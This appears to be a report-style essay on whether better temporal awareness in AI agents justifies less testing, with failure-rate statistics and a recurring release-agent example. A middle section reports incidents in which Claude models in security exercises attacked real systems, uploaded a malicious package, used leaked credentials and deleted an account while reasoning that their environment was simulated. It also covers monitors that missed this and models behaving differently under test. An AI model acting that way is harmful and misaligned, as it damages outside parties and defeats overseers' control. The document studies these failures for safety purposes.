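Sifakis offers the best theoretical support. Researchers have tried three ways to build agents that can reason: making models larger, adding symbolic reasoning from the start, and teaching agents a model of the world. Sifakis sees these approaches converging on designs in which an agent must know about a changing world and anticipate how it will behave. The agent needs both because it chooses only some of the actions that affect it, and the rest come from its environment, like an opponent's moves in chess.

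Sifakis also separates transient goals, which an agent completes and sets aside, from invariant goals, which it must always respect. Publishing the update is a transient goal, and never releasing during a freeze is an invariant one. The agent can respect a freeze only if it tracks whether one is in force, so in a changing setting it needs some temporal awareness to follow even a simple rule reliably.

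Sifakis's account of trust also supports the argument, because it holds that an agent's trustworthiness depends on both how it behaves and how it uses its knowledge when it decides. Suppose two agents have each made 300 releases without a mistake. One checked the channel every time because an objection might have arrived. The other released at 18:00 out of habit, and no objection ever came. Only the agent that checked gives the second team a reason for confidence.

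Sifakis does not conclude that agents with better temporal awareness need less testing, noting that prediction can't settle a conflict between goals and that people trust traditional systems because of evidence. Sifakis calls for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks, but considers this impossible with today's AI components.

### How many failures are about time?

The tests of stale information, broken plans and slow reactions leave little doubt that misjudging time causes some failures. The benefit of fixing this depends on how many. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction f of its releases, timing causes a share s of those failures, and better temporal awareness prevents a share e of the timing failures. The remaining failure rate is:

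`f × (1 − s × e)`

If the agent fails on 2% of releases and timing causes half of those failures, better temporal awareness could lower the rate to 1.2% by preventing 80% of the timing failures. Preventing all of them would lower it only to 1%.

Nobody seems to have measured s for agents that move from one workplace to another. Gaia2 gives only a rough clue, since GPT-5 failed most of its timed tasks even when its reasoning took no simulated time. s is probably lower when the new context differs mainly in its rules, as it does for the second team.

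### Does the skill carry over?

Biedenkapp (2026) argues in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained by trial and error often fail in settings only slightly different from the ones they trained in. This is a position paper without new experiments. In its model of the problem, the agent sees the same kinds of states and has the same actions in every context, but the context determines how the environment responds, what earns a reward and where the agent starts.

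Biedenkapp's toy example has two contexts (c is 0 or 1), two actions (a is 0 or 1) and the reward:

`r = a ⊕ c`

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the two teams, let a be 1 if the agent releases at 18:00 after hearing nothing, and let c be 1 if the team treats silence as a no.

| Action | First team: silence means yes (c = 0) | Second team: silence means no (c = 1) |
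|---|---|---|
| Release (a = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Hold (a = 0) | 0 | 1 |

An agent that is equally likely to be on either team, and doesn't know which, averages 0.5 whatever it does. A better clock doesn't help, because the time and the silence are the same on both teams.

However, an agent can sometimes work out its context from what it observes. Biedenkapp describes methods that estimate the context from past observations and update the estimate as the agent works, and notes a recent success with real robots. The release agent could read the second team's old messages and notice that every release had two approvals. This uses temporal awareness, since the agent has to follow events and revise its understanding of the context. But without a history to read, the agent might have to learn the rule from its own mistakes, which means making an unauthorized release first.

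Another remedy is to train agents in many settings, but they then tend to learn behavior that works well on average and less well in each particular setting. For example, an agent that settled on one interval for rechecking the channel would suit neither a busy team nor a quiet one. Training for the worst case makes the agent too cautious.

Contexts also change in different ways. Conditions imposed from outside, such as the ground under a walking robot or a team's approval policy, usually stay the same for a while and then change suddenly. Conditions that depend on the agent's own actions, such as a robot's battery level or an agent's backlog of work, tend to change gradually. Biedenkapp treats learning from both at once as an open problem, so an agent that handles one kind of change well may not handle the other.

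The experiments suggest that language models handle small changes of context better than large ones. Trained models did fairly well with new subjects in TicToc and with new goals in familiar games in Schneider and colleagues' study, but ChronoState's model struggled with a rule it had not practiced by itself. Even a change of harness and provider made GPT-6 Astra less punctual in AgentTime. None of these experiments moved an agent between real teams with different rules.

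As Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, the well-known "time horizon" measurement uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty and does not test whether an agent can track or control its own runtime. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons for many of them. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The model might finish in 20 minutes and be unable to report how long it took.

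### Agents that saw the signs and went on

Four incidents unintentionally tested the claim that an agent will stop when it notices trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyzes these incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were therefore in a different context from the one their instructions described. Their runs included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

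In one incident, an internal research model lost its target partway through an exercise because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. The model detected the loss, searched for the machine and reached the real internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens considering whether that internet was real. One reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which it judged too fast for a real connection. It also considered whether the date was false and the exercise was running in a sealed copy of the internet set in the future.

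The model paid attention to the date and measured delays, but used both to support the wrong conclusion. It went on to attack neighboring machines, which it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company, which was encouraging. But when Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 12 stretches to have an even chance of stopping, and it might never stop if its decisions depended strongly on each other.

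Claude Mythos 5 did more serious harm. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

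Anthropic reran parts of these three incidents with changes to what the model saw.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%). |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs. |
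| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before it acted | It stopped in 90% of runs. |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs. |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real | It backed off in every run. |
| Research model | A command for ending an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. |
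| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | It acted in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data. |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the user forbidding access | It never acted. |

### Understanding or conduct?

Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that it was working with real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result by itself, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly did so for about 1%. It also became less likely to admit that its actions might affect real systems. It admitted this in up to 88% of replies shortly after committing to upload the package, but in around 15% about 180 actions later, even though the evidence had been accumulating.

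Simple ignorance doesn't easily explain that pattern. The model's reading of its situation seems to have shifted to fit the plan it had already chosen. The reruns support this, since stronger evidence changed what it said much more than what it did. But an explicit statement that the host was real did deter it, so its beliefs affected its actions to some extent. The episode looks mainly like a failure of conduct, which then damaged the model's understanding.

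Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time when asked that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorization. It understood its surroundings but not its permissions, which it almost never questioned. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Before the release agent's first release, someone on the second team could ask it the same question.

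In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and recognized that the task had become impossible. It tried to quit, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into another organization's machine. An agent can stop only if someone has given it a working way to do so, as the research model's reruns also suggest.

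More accurate clocks and fresher observations would not have fixed any of this, because the models already had plenty of evidence. The fading reminder is especially worrying for the release agent. If an instruction has much less effect after three turns of the agent's own activity, the agent could read that the freeze has been extended, run a few tests and then release anyway.

These jobs were unusual, though, because the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning, so the improvement seems to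 come from training aimed at conduct.

The incidents are also a reason to be cautious about relying on an agent's own account of what it understands. In July, Anthropic reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed those targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said.

### How much testing could the skill replace?

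A clean record gives a limit on how often an agent fails, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

With n = 300, this gives the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier, with 95% confidence. The true failure rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from this record. At 1%, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would fail about twice a day.

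Stricter limits take much longer to verify. To show that the same agent fails less than once a year on average, a team would need about 219,000 actions without a failure, which is three years of work. Showing that it meets Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for a single agent.

The limit covers only situations like those in the sample, so even a long record can provide little evidence about rare events. If one release in 20 meets an objection, 300 releases include only about 15 objections, and an agent that handled all 15 correctly might still mishandle up to 18% of objections. The successes must also be independent. If the agent made its 300 releases over ten days, and everything that could go wrong depended on who was on call that day, the record would amount to ten trials, and the limit would be 26%.

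When an agent moves to a new team, the relevant sample size is the number of teams it has already worked with. Suppose that the agent either suits a team's way of working or doesn't, and that its past teams are a random sample of the teams that might use it.

| Teams on which the agent has worked without trouble | Share of similar teams it might still not suit |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
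| 30 | up to 10% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

The release agent's six months with the first team count as experience in one context, however many updates it published. Waymo's record has a similar weakness, because its many millions of miles come from only a few cities.

These limits assume that the second team knows nothing about the agent except its record. A team with other evidence can reasonably ask for a shorter trial. Bayesian statistics, which combines new data with earlier knowledge, can treat that evidence as successes already seen. If the agent's temporal awareness counted as 100 clean releases, the second team would need about 200 of its own to reach the 1% limit.

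This is the most defensible form of the claim that the skill reduces testing. But the figure of 100 needs evidence, such as a comparison of how agents with and without the skill did on many new teams. Without such data, a team that picks a number is just deciding to test less.

Reliability researchers would rather have a track record in each context. That is a sound principle, but building the record can be slow. A team that publishes two updates a week would need almost three years to collect 300. A general skill would be most valuable to teams like this, because they can't gather much evidence themselves. But these teams also gain the least from autonomy, because a person can approve two updates a week with little effort.

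### When safety rests on limited abilities

Better temporal awareness could also weaken one reason for thinking that agents are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

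A judgment of this kind can become outdated as models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger. The reviewers again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

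A sense of time can help an agent pursue unwanted aims as well as its user's. Nobody has shown that the skills tested so far would change METR's conclusion, and a catastrophe is very different from a release during a freeze. Still, a developer whose safety case depends on what its models can't do should review that case when it adds an ability, and it would be odd to cite that ability as a reason for less supervision without such a review.

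### Limits outside the agent

People seem to give an agent more autonomy based on their own experience with it. In Anthropic's study, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. This resembles an informal trial, though the study does not show whether the users had seen enough to justify the change.

A team can run such a trial in stages. At first, the agent only proposes releases, and the team compares its proposals with what the engineers do. Next, the agent publishes each update only after a person approves it. It may then publish minor updates by itself, and finally major ones. If it fails, the team moves it back a stage. The team should also deliberately extend a freeze, change the on-call engineer or raise an objection, because an ordinary month may contain few such events.

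Staged trials have a weakness too, because an agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic lists this in its report among the things it may have underestimated. In the simulated version of the security exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to tell what they would have done in a real environment. A trial on real but minor updates avoids some of this uncertainty.

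Expiring permissions work even if the agent misjudges the situation. The release system could give the agent a permission that covers one named update, works once, and is valid only from 18:00 to 18:10. If the agent wakes at 17:58:30 or gets the time zone wrong by an hour, the system refuses the command. If objections arrive once every ten hours on average, the chance that one arrives while the permission is valid is about 1.7%, compared with 33% for a four-hour permission.

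A permission can become stale as well. If someone extends the freeze to 19:00 in the message channel but doesn't change the permission, the system will still accept a release at 18:00. The team has to link the permission to the freeze, or make the engineer who extends the freeze cancel the permission. Permissions that expire are also unsuitable where doing nothing causes the harm. If the timer publishes at 18:00 unless the agent cancels, and the agent's permission to cancel has expired, the agent can't prevent a bad release.

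Automatic monitors are another outside check, if they don't rely too much on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

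Temporal awareness is still useful under limits like these because it lets the agent do more within them. An agent that knows its permission ends at 18:10 will start its twenty-minute tests at 17:40. If it started them at 18:00, its permission would expire before they finished, and it would have to ask a person for new permission.
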